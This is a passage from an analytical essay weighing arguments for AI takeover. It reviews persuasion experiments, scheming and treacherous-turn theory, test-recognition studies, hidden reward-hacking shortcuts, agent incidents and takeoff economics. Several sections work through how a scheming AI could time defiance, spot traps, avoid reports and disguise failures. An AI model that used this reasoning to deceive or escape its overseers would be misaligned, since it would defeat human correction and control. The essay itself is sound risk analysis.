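| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations was 92% as accurate as the people themselves, but that is less impressive than it sounds, because always giving the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure.

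A model could also predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. Suppose you would answer yes to some question nine times in ten, depending on your mood. Two of your answers would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but someone who always guessed yes would be right 90% of the time. A better model could therefore beat people's own consistency of 79.5%, though it still couldn't predict your moods.

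Richer data didn't improve predictions of what people did with money. In five games with real stakes, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the simulations did no better than guessing the average choice. This matters because manipulators usually want people to act, not just hold an opinion.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They gave language models 1,784 people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared these "digital twins" with the people themselves in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twin and person was 0.20, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. On a measure of how close their answers were to the people's, the twins scored 74.8%. Models given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, and models given no information about the person scored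 73.4%.

Results from an earlier test on the same pool of people had looked much better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the test reached 72% accuracy for 2,058 people, or 88% of their own consistency. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier test didn't compare the twins with models given only demographics, and that it relied on well-known experiments that may have been in the models' training data.

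Park's team got better results partly because they asked about familiar topics and gave the model each person's answers to related questions. A manipulator has to predict how someone will react to a message they haven't seen before, which is closer to what Peng's team tested.

To choose a message, though, an AI only has to rank the candidates correctly. Park and colleagues also simulated five published experiments. The simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, but the simulated and real effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92. Five experiments is a very small sample, and the effects were averages over a thousand people. The results suggest that an AI could learn which message works best on people like Dave, but not whether that message would work on Dave himself.

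A simulated person can also be realistic without matching anyone in particular. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) describes a simulated target whose beliefs change during a conversation. The target scored 81 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary language models playing the same role. An AI could use such a target to practise persuasion in general.

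### What makes an AI persuasive

If AI persuaded people mainly by predicting how each individual would respond, giving it personal data should make it much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with experiments later published in *Science*. They had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the models shifted ratings 9.4 points further than in a control group. The team also measured how much various changes added to this effect.

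| Change to the AI | Points added |
| --- | --- |
| Trained scorer picks the best reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Trained scorer picks the best reply (leading commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.43 |

The personal data included the listener's starting opinion and their reasons for it. Some versions also included nine other facts, such as age and political party. No method of using the data added more than one point.

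The scorer is the closest thing here to the strong form. It was a language model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn it compared 12 to 20 possible replies, and the AI sent the one with the highest score. This helped the open models a lot, even though the scorer was nothing like an emulation of the listener. Most of the gain must have come from predicting what persuades people in general, since adding personal data made little difference.

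Knowing someone may still help an AI persuade them. An AI with years of Dave's private messages would know far more than his age and party. Even the AIs without personal data could read what people wrote during the conversation, and conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

Other evidence on personal data is mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment with 900 participants in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. The two differed in both the type of persuader and the information available, so the comparison can't show how much the information contributed. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), tailored messages have beaten generic ones in some studies, but other large studies found little benefit over a strong generic prompt.

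It was also unclear until recently whether AI persuaded better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with much stronger human opponents in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. After the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that beat them, it still led by 4.1 points.

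The lead seems to have come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

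An AI can be better than humans at persuading people even if it is bad at working out what they think. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, made a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policies. Revealing two particular facts would win the target over, but revealing everything would lead the target to choose a different policy. When the target was a strictly rational program and the persuader had to find out what information and preferences it had, OpenAI's model o3 did no better than chance, while humans did moderately well. When the targets were human, o3 did better than the human persuaders, though the lead was statistically significant only when the persuaders could see what the target knew and valued. o3 is an old model, so its failure with the program is weak evidence about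 current AI, but its success with people shows that persuasion doesn't require a good model of the other person's mind.

These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI would probably have to keep talking to people to have lasting political influence, but to get Dave to open a box, it would only have to persuade him for long enough to open it.

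### Acting against your own interests

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think tests provide only weak evidence about this when people lose little or nothing by agreeing. One of their examples is a test in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily.

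That objection also applies to the last of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. The AI did much better, but few people would say that giving away a pound harms their interests.

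In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested something closer to manipulation by asking 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to push those books, 61.2% did. When people using the chatbot were warned and the books were labelled "Sponsored", the figure was 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

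The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they weren't necessarily worse for the reader. People who had talked to the pushy chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. The experiment didn't compare the chatbot with human salespeople, so it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction either.

Even if the prediction is right, it offers less protection than it seems to, because an AI may not have to persuade people to act against their interests if it can mislead them about what their interests are. If Dave opens the box because he believes the AI will cure his daughter, for example, he thinks he is acting in his own interests. In the 2026 political conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied.

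### Asking three hundred people

The other version of the weak form relies on asking many people, so the AI doesn't have to know in advance who will agree. Like the escape plan that works one time in a hundred, a request that works on only 1% of people has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts.

Whether people respond independently matters a lot. Suppose instead that the request is equally likely to work on 2% of people or on nobody, perhaps because everyone has had the same security training. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 300 agrees falls to 50%.

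People who refuse an AI's request may also report it. If the first report leads someone to shut the AI down, the AI's chance of success depends heavily on how often people report such requests.

| Share of refusals that people report | Chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it |
| --- | --- |
| None | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |

An AI could try to be subtler, but it would then persuade fewer people. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. Since 20% would have chosen one by chance, the chatbot lost about half its influence. Its users' score for identifying the promoted books also fell by about half, from 17.9% to 9.5%. If hiding its intentions similarly halved both the success rate and the reporting rate in the 1-in-100 row, the AI's chance would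 go from 50% to 48%. Hiding would help only if it reduced the reporting rate by a larger proportion than the success rate.

A little prediction would help the AI more. If it could pick out gullible people well enough to raise its success rate from 1% to 5%, its chance in the same row would rise from 50% to 84%. It would need only a rough guess about each person, like the guesses fraudsters already make.

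People can also learn to resist. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model in training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by AI afterwards, though the result was only just statistically significant. If everyone in the example had that training, the AI's success rate would fall from 1% to about 0.58%, but an AI that could ask 300 people without anyone reporting it would still have an 83% chance of persuading at least one. Getting people to report even one refusal in a hundred would protect them better than the training, if somebody acted on the first report.

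## Deceiving overseers

People can report an AI only if it does something suspicious, and a more patient AI would do nothing suspicious until people could no longer stop it.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on its operators once it is strong enough. The weak AI cooperates because its operators could shut it down or change its goals. The LessWrong post *Treacherous Turn* adds that it may also gain from trading with people. Those reasons disappear once it can resist shutdown and take what it wants. Its operators may trust it most just before it turns on them, because they will have watched it behave better as it got smarter.

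*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, explains how training might produce such an AI. In its toy example, a robot moves around a grid of nine squares for five rounds. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. The developers can correct the robot only after rounds one and two. If it goes to B in the first round, they change its goal, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, they leave its goal alone, and it reaches B in the remaining three.

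This strategy makes sense only if the robot cares about later rounds, has some idea of which behavior training rewards, and expects the threat of correction to end. Hubinger and colleagues add that the robot needs to understand only the pressure it is under, not the training process.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the chance of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat better than humans, has goals, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods. His main reason is that doing well in training may be a good way to gain power later. If so, a very wide range of goals would give an AI that reason to do well in training, and far fewer honest goals would lead to the same performance. He also takes some comfort from the extra reasoning a schemer has to do, which may hurt its performance, and from the possibility that training would change its goals however well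 it behaves.

### What a schemer has to predict

A schemer has to know what its overseers reward, whether a situation is a test, and when open defiance would succeed.

Knowing what overseers reward is the easiest of these, because training provides constant feedback about it. An AI can also read about how companies train AI.

Recognising tests is harder, but a schemer that can't recognise them can behave well all the time. OpenAI published a small-scale example of this. A model had instructions not to use code for a calculation. It considered whether anyone would find out if it did, concluded that a monitor might, and followed the instruction.

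A longer version of the grid example shows how cheap this caution is. Suppose 100 rounds remain, and the robot thinks there is a chance r that the next round is the last one in which its developers can correct it. If it goes to B now, it expects to reach B

100 × (1 − r) + 1 × r

times. If it waits one round, it will reach B 99 times either way. Going now is better only if r is below 1/99, or about 1%. The robot doesn't have to predict when training will end, because waiting costs it one visit and a mistake costs it 98.

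But waiting helps only if the checks eventually stop. If the developers checked a random 1% of rounds forever, the robot would gain nothing by waiting and would do best to start going to B immediately. Over 100 rounds, it would get there about 63 times on average, and the developers would have a 63% chance of catching it. An AI that wants one large prize, such as escape, might still wait for a better opportunity.

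### When defiance pays

Suppose an AI gains G if open defiance succeeds and loses L if its overseers catch it, both compared with continuing to behave. If p is the chance of success, defiance pays when

p × G > (1 − p) × L,

which means p > L/(G + L).

| Loss compared with the gain | Chance of success needed |
| --- | --- |
| A tenth as large | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

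The loss includes any better chances the AI would have had later. An AI that expects to become much stronger therefore has a lot to lose by acting early, but one that expects its developers to replace it next month might act even if it is unlikely to succeed, because it would give up little by failing.

Even the 99% row doesn't require near-perfect prediction, because the AI only has to forecast whether anyone will stop it. You could be 99.8% sure that Komodo would beat Carlsen over five games without predicting a single move. If an AI were that far ahead of its overseers, it could be just as confident of winning without predicting each of their actions.

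The outcome is much harder to forecast if the two sides are closely matched. It might then depend on whether one engineer happens to read a log on a Sunday, which an AI may have no way of knowing. Chess programs have also played a huge number of games, but an AI can't rehearse a takeover in the real world to find out how people respond.

An AI that forecasts badly may still be dangerous, though, because the threshold applies to what the AI believes. Carlsmith discusses AIs that scheme because they overestimate their chance of success. Suppose twenty AIs each think they have a 95% chance of escaping when the real chance is 10%. If their attempts are independent and nobody stops the rest after the first failure, there is an 88% chance that at least one escapes.

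An AI might also wait for a crisis instead of predicting one. Hubinger and colleagues describe a scenario from Christiano in which many AIs run important infrastructure. People could recover if one AI defected, but perhaps not if many did at once. Christiano thought such a mass defection might first happen during a war or a natural disaster. Each AI might then only have to notice that other systems were already failing.

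### Can a model tell a test from real use?

Overseers who want to catch a schemer have to make a test look real, so they face much the same problem as the AI that wanted to put copies of Dave in a convincing copy of his room. They can't simulate a whole company with all its staff and customers, and they will overlook some details of the real world. They do have one large advantage, because they can copy the AI exactly and run it thousands of times, while the AI can't copy them.

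Some tests are hard to disguise even if every detail is realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to AI. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test.

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of models' ability to recognize tests in 2025, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026). They showed nine leading models transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which an AI had worked as an agent, which means ranking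 17% and 5% of such pairs wrongly. The best model did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American companies scored higher than its predecessors. The transcripts differ from the 2025 ones, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The study also had no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether newer models have overtaken people.

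These measurements are less reliable than they look. Rewording the question could change a model's score by up to 0.08. Every model was also more likely to classify a transcript as real use if one of Anthropic's Claude models had written the AI's side. The real conversations came from public collections, which probably don't match what any one company's users do.

Recognising a test when asked is also different from noticing one unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document published with the model, reported that the model mentioned being in a test in 20% of cases at first, rising to 80% during training. Models can also notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts could be distinguished from real ones by the internal activity of all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

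The most important question is whether models act differently when they think they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite several studies, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness and the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed too. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes tests for scheming in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning, so some of their good behaviour was a response to the test. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that a model's ability to detect tests can differ substantially from how much its behaviour changes.

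Even an AUROC of 0.89 might not be enough for a schemer, because real chances to escape are presumably rare and overseers can set traps. Suppose 99 of every 100 apparent chances are traps, and the AI's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for traps and for real chances. It can choose how cautious to be:

| Share of traps it mistakes for real chances | Share of real chances it recognises | Risk that a chance it takes is a trap |
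| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% | 30% |
| 1 in a million | 0.13% | 7% |

If the loss is nine times the gain, only the risk in the last row is low enough for the AI to act, and it would have to pass up about 800 real chances for each one it took. If only half of the apparent chances were traps, the risk in the first row would be 3.5%, and the AI could act much sooner. Nobody knows whether the bell curves hold for such extreme cases, but the calculation suggests that overseers can gain a lot from setting more traps, even if they can't make each trap more convincing.

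### Concealment without a plan

The weak form of the argument doesn't depend on the AI deceiving its overseers. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its good behaviour before then isn't a trick, so it never has to predict what its overseers will check.

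Training can also produce concealment directly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning, and in which the model sometimes took shortcuts to score well. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

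Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. That suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although this was a small run and not part of any model Google released.

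None of this requires the model to know that anyone is reading. When a model tries a task many times, some attempts mention the shortcut and others don't. If the ones that mention it get lower scores, training makes them rarer. Moths came to match the bark they rest on in a similar way, without knowing what birds can see. The results don't rule out that Google's model understood that training was shaping its reasoning, but they can be explained without it.

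A model's reasoning may become misleading even when training doesn't target it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a common penalty for drifting too far from earlier behaviour led models to cheat on tasks while their reasoning described solving them honestly.

Training hides only the signs that it penalises, so a different check could still reveal the behaviour. It also doesn't give the model a secret goal or the ability to judge when to defy anyone, but it can remove a warning that overseers were relying on. AI agents can do serious harm without near-perfect foresight in any case. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents did so when they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

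### Would people catch a clumsy schemer first?

Sceptics of the treacherous turn argue that the first AIs to try scheming will be bad at it, so people will catch them and learn what to look for. This assumes that capabilities grow slowly enough for clumsy schemers to come before skilled ones.

How much a clean record shows depends on how clumsy a schemer would be. Start with Carlsmith's 25% and suppose an AI passes 50 independent tests. If a schemer would fail each test 5% of the time, it would pass all 50 only 7.7% of the time, and the probability that this AI is a schemer falls to

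(0.25 × 0.077) / (0.25 × 0.077 + 0.75) ≈ 2.5%.

If a schemer would fail only one test in a thousand, the probability barely falls, to 24%. The claim that tests are worthless therefore depends on a schemer being almost perfect, at least on the tests people run. But the tests may not be independent, because a schemer that recognises one might recognise the other 49 for the same reason.

Widespread use also makes it harder for an error-prone scheming AI to stay hidden. If it reveals its scheming in one conversation in a million and has ten million conversations a day, it will do so about ten times a day.

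Somebody still has to notice the slips, however. If 1% of those conversations contain an ordinary mistake, the ten slips are hidden among 100,000 ordinary mistakes, and each may look like another bug. Even much larger incidents can go unnoticed for a while. OpenAI was not aware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

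People may also see a warning and not do enough about it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such cases and investigate the worst. Known mistakes can also recur. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, at least the second time it had made this kind of mistake.

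Acting on a warning can make things worse if developers train the AI not to show the sign that gave it away, because the AI might stop showing the sign but keep misbehaving. The sceptics are right that early schemers would probably make mistakes, but people will learn from those mistakes only if they keep some of their checks out of training. Google could count the silent shortcuts because the solutions contained evidence of them. A schemer that is still behaving well produces good solutions, so its overseers would need other evidence, such as its internal activity or what it does when it falls for a trap.

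## Rapid takeoff and technology built without slow experiments

Overseers can learn from an early schemer's mistakes only if they have time, and a rapid takeoff would leave them very little. People who think one could happen argue that AI could take over AI research and go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman within days, weeks or months. They argue that the resulting superintelligence could then invent a technology powerful enough to determine who controls the world, and build it before anyone could respond.

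Both claims assume that something can replace slow experiments. AI researchers find out whether an idea works by training models with it, which takes chips and time. An AI could skip the training only if it knew the result in advance. Inventing a new machine takes laboratory experiments, which an AI could skip only by calculating how matter will behave, and that can take more computation than anyone has. One claim could be true without the other, since an AI might improve itself in a month and then need years to build its first working machine.

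### Naam's model of self-improvement

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam gives a simple reason to doubt that AI could improve itself so fast. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, so doubling the intelligence takes four times the work. A team of people builds an AI twice as able as the whole team. The AI can do twice the team's work, but doubling the work multiplies intelligence by only √2 (about 1.41).

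Naam first concluded that the AI's successor would be only 70% as able as the AI itself, since 1.41 is about 70% of 2. Gwern objected that this can't be right, because the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as able. In Naam's updated version, the AI improves on itself by about 40%, its successor manages 19%, and the gains keep shrinking. The total improvement is

2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2,

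so the AI's intelligence doubles once and then stalls.

The stall depends on a fixed amount of computing. Gwern points out that you can also describe the same model as one where each doubling needs more computing than the last. If each doubling takes four times the work of the last, the doublings can continue as long as a company can run four times as many copies of each new generation. Better algorithms also let the company run more copies on the same chips, so the gains can compound. Gwern adds that the growth doesn't have to go on forever. Even in Naam's model, the final AI is four times as able as the team that built the first one.

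Naam also points to Intel, which has the combined brainpower of tens of thousands of people and uses its chips to design better ones, yet chips have kept doubling in performance at a roughly constant rate. But Intel's engineers didn't think any faster as the chips got faster. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who invented Solomonoff induction, imagined AIs doing that work. If the first doubling of chip speed took them two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

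Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the whole question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, where most of the factors aren't known precisely enough. People know somewhat more about the factors for AI now than in 2014.

### How short a cycle can get

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains what would stop Solomonoff's process. The AIs could reach infinity in a finite time only if they shrank the time per cycle of improvement towards zero, however large the gain from each cycle.

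Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and the first takes six months to build. Ten generations would multiply capability by about a thousand.

| Time to build each generation | Time for ten generations |
| --- | --- |
| Always six months | 5 years |
| Half as long as the last, but never under a month | 17.5 months |
| Half as long as the last, with no minimum | 12 months |

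Forethought thinks there is likely a minimum time that a cycle of AI improvement can take. Some cycles take seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software that feeds it its tasks, but they improve only a small part of the system, and there would soon be nothing left there to improve. Designing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months. Forethought therefore expects growth to speed up, settle at a fast but steady rate, and then level off.

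It also criticises people who assume that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence and then treat the result as omniscient. The growth might stop much sooner, and even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments.

### Do experiments hold back AI research?

Sceptics of rapid takeoff think the supply of chips would limit how much automation could speed up AI research. A company could run millions of AI researchers, but they would all be waiting for the same chips to test their ideas, just as a hundred cooks sharing one oven can't bake more pizzas than it holds.

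Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough cooks can make up for a missing oven. If it is below 1, the oven sets a ceiling. Tom Davidson uses the same idea in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with a parameter ρ that equals 1 − 1/σ. Let K be the computing power for experiments and L the amount of research labour, both set to 1 today. The pace of progress is then

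Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed 2^(1/|ρ|).

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 32 times | No limit |

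Estimates of ρ for the rest of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, and sceptics have used the figure for American manufacturing, about −0.4. Davidson thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is more likely for AI research. The economic studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, so applying them to a thousandfold increase is a guess. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the manufacturing data don't measure the effect of workers' ability at all.

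Davidson's best point is that experiments need less compute as algorithms become more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that each of these still needs as large a share of a company's chips. But the number of experiments of that size that the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, and progress didn't slow down.

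He also mentions an extreme case in which a vast number of AIs replace the experiment completely by reasoning through a neural network's arithmetic themselves. He doesn't expect this to be feasible. The AIs would need chips to think with, and running the experiment would surely take far less computing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58, meaning researchers can replace computing quite easily. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, counting experiments the size of the biggest models instead of raw computing. Those experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, and the estimate fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative,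 but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The researchers have only 27 data points and don't know which version is right. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. If that ratio changed much over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

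The two versions differ mainly over whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably shows what would happen at full size, a company can run a thousand small tests for the price of one full-size test. Researchers already do some of this. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can forecast how strong a model will be from its loss, a measure of how well it predicts text. Such forecasts replace some experiments and don't require a detailed simulation.

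### How much faster AI research would have to go

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match a given model to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency takes 6.4 years. Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as a gain of that size within a year on the same hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10% to 40%. In *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, Ryan Greenblatt gives a somewhat higher figure, but his is the probability that such an explosion is possible at all.

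To fit 6.4 years of progress into one year, research has to run at 6.4 times today's pace on average, or faster if new ideas get harder to find. That is possible if ρ is −0.2 but not if it is −0.4. Fitting the same progress into a month requires 77 times today's pace, which is impossible if ρ is −0.2. Reaching that pace would take about 200,000 times today's research labour if ρ is −0.1, and about 6,000 times if ρ is 0.

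These speeds also imply how well the AIs would have to predict which ideas will work. Suppose that one in a hundred of the ideas researchers test today works, and that the AIs can't reduce the resources each test takes. For takeoff to take a year, 6.4% of the ideas the AIs choose to test would have to work, which would be a big improvement but doesn't seem outlandish. For it to take a month, 77% would have to work, and the AIs would be running experiments mainly to confirm what they already knew. Both percentages would be lower if tests took fewer resources.

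Greenblatt estimates that companies have achieved their yearly algorithmic gains by increasing research labour about 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold each year. He considers labour's share of the gains crucial, because if nearly all of them came from hardware, extra researchers, human or AI, would add relatively little.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether AI progress is already self-sustaining. They measured capabilities on an index that combines many benchmarks. They estimated that progress would accelerate without extra staff or chips if each one-unit gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, each one-unit gain has made it around 9% more productive. They stress that both numbers are very rough and that the 9% has been rising, so progress could become self-sustaining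 soon.

They also describe how a burst of progress might stall. Suppose half the computing in a training run goes to steps that AI can improve and half to steps that it can't. Even if AI eliminated all the computing in the first half, the run would still need half as much as before. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

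Evidence from inside the companies is hard to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR found that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and credited AI with 80% of the increase. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

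labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

If AI quadruples the effective labour, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast, or four times as fast if the company also quadruples its research computing. In this formula ρ is 0, so computing never puts a hard limit on the speed of progress, but it still accounts for much of that speed.

Faster progress doesn't prove there is a feedback loop either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to models trained to reason.

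### The nanofactory plan

Even if AI research does take off and produces a superintelligence within a year, the superintelligence still has to turn its intelligence into power over the physical world. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, it designs a tiny factory on a computer and gets people to assemble it without knowing what they are making. That factory builds a better one, which builds a weapon that kills everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since he expects it to think of something better.

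titotal, the computational physicist who wrote about the band gap, counts five things that the AI has to get right. It must fool the people who do the assembly, design a first factory that works, get that factory to build the second, design an effective weapon, and make the weapon work everywhere at once. titotal thinks that fooling people briefly would be easy and that mistakes in building the second factory would cost little. The other steps look much harder. titotal is more than 99% sure that at least one of the five is beyond practical computation, if the AI gets only a few tries and almost no experiments.

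These are guesses, as titotal says, and nobody knows the true difficulty of any step. But a plan with five steps needs very reliable predictions even if every step is feasible. If each step has an independent 80% chance of working the first time, the whole plan works

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

of the time. To reach 90% overall, each step needs a 98% chance.

If each step has an 80% chance of working, giving the AI three tries per step raises the whole plan's chance of success from 33% to 96%. titotal answers that experiments take time and that each failure gives people a chance to notice. Under the table's assumptions, the AI can retry without limit, but people notice one failure in ten and then stop it.

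| Chance that an attempt at a step works | All five steps work first time | All five work before people notice a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 33% | 88% |
| 50% | 3% | 62% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 4% |

Retrying helps a lot in every row, but an AI that predicts poorly still usually gets caught. It would do better if it could make its failures look like ordinary accidents.

Another reply is that the AI doesn't have to choose this plan. If it had three independent plans, each with a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 70%. The plans probably wouldn't be independent, though, because an AI that misjudged how tiny machines behave would make the same mistake in every plan that relied on them. It would also need to survive the failure of the first plan to try the second. titotal accepts that other routes to taking over might be easier.

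The reply that seems strongest to me as an argument about danger is that people may simply give the AI a laboratory.

A company that wants new medicines or materials has good reason to let an AI design its experiments and read the results. The AI wouldn't need to hide its failures, because people expect some experiments to fail. It would still have to hide what the experiments were for and wait for the results.

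### Thinkism

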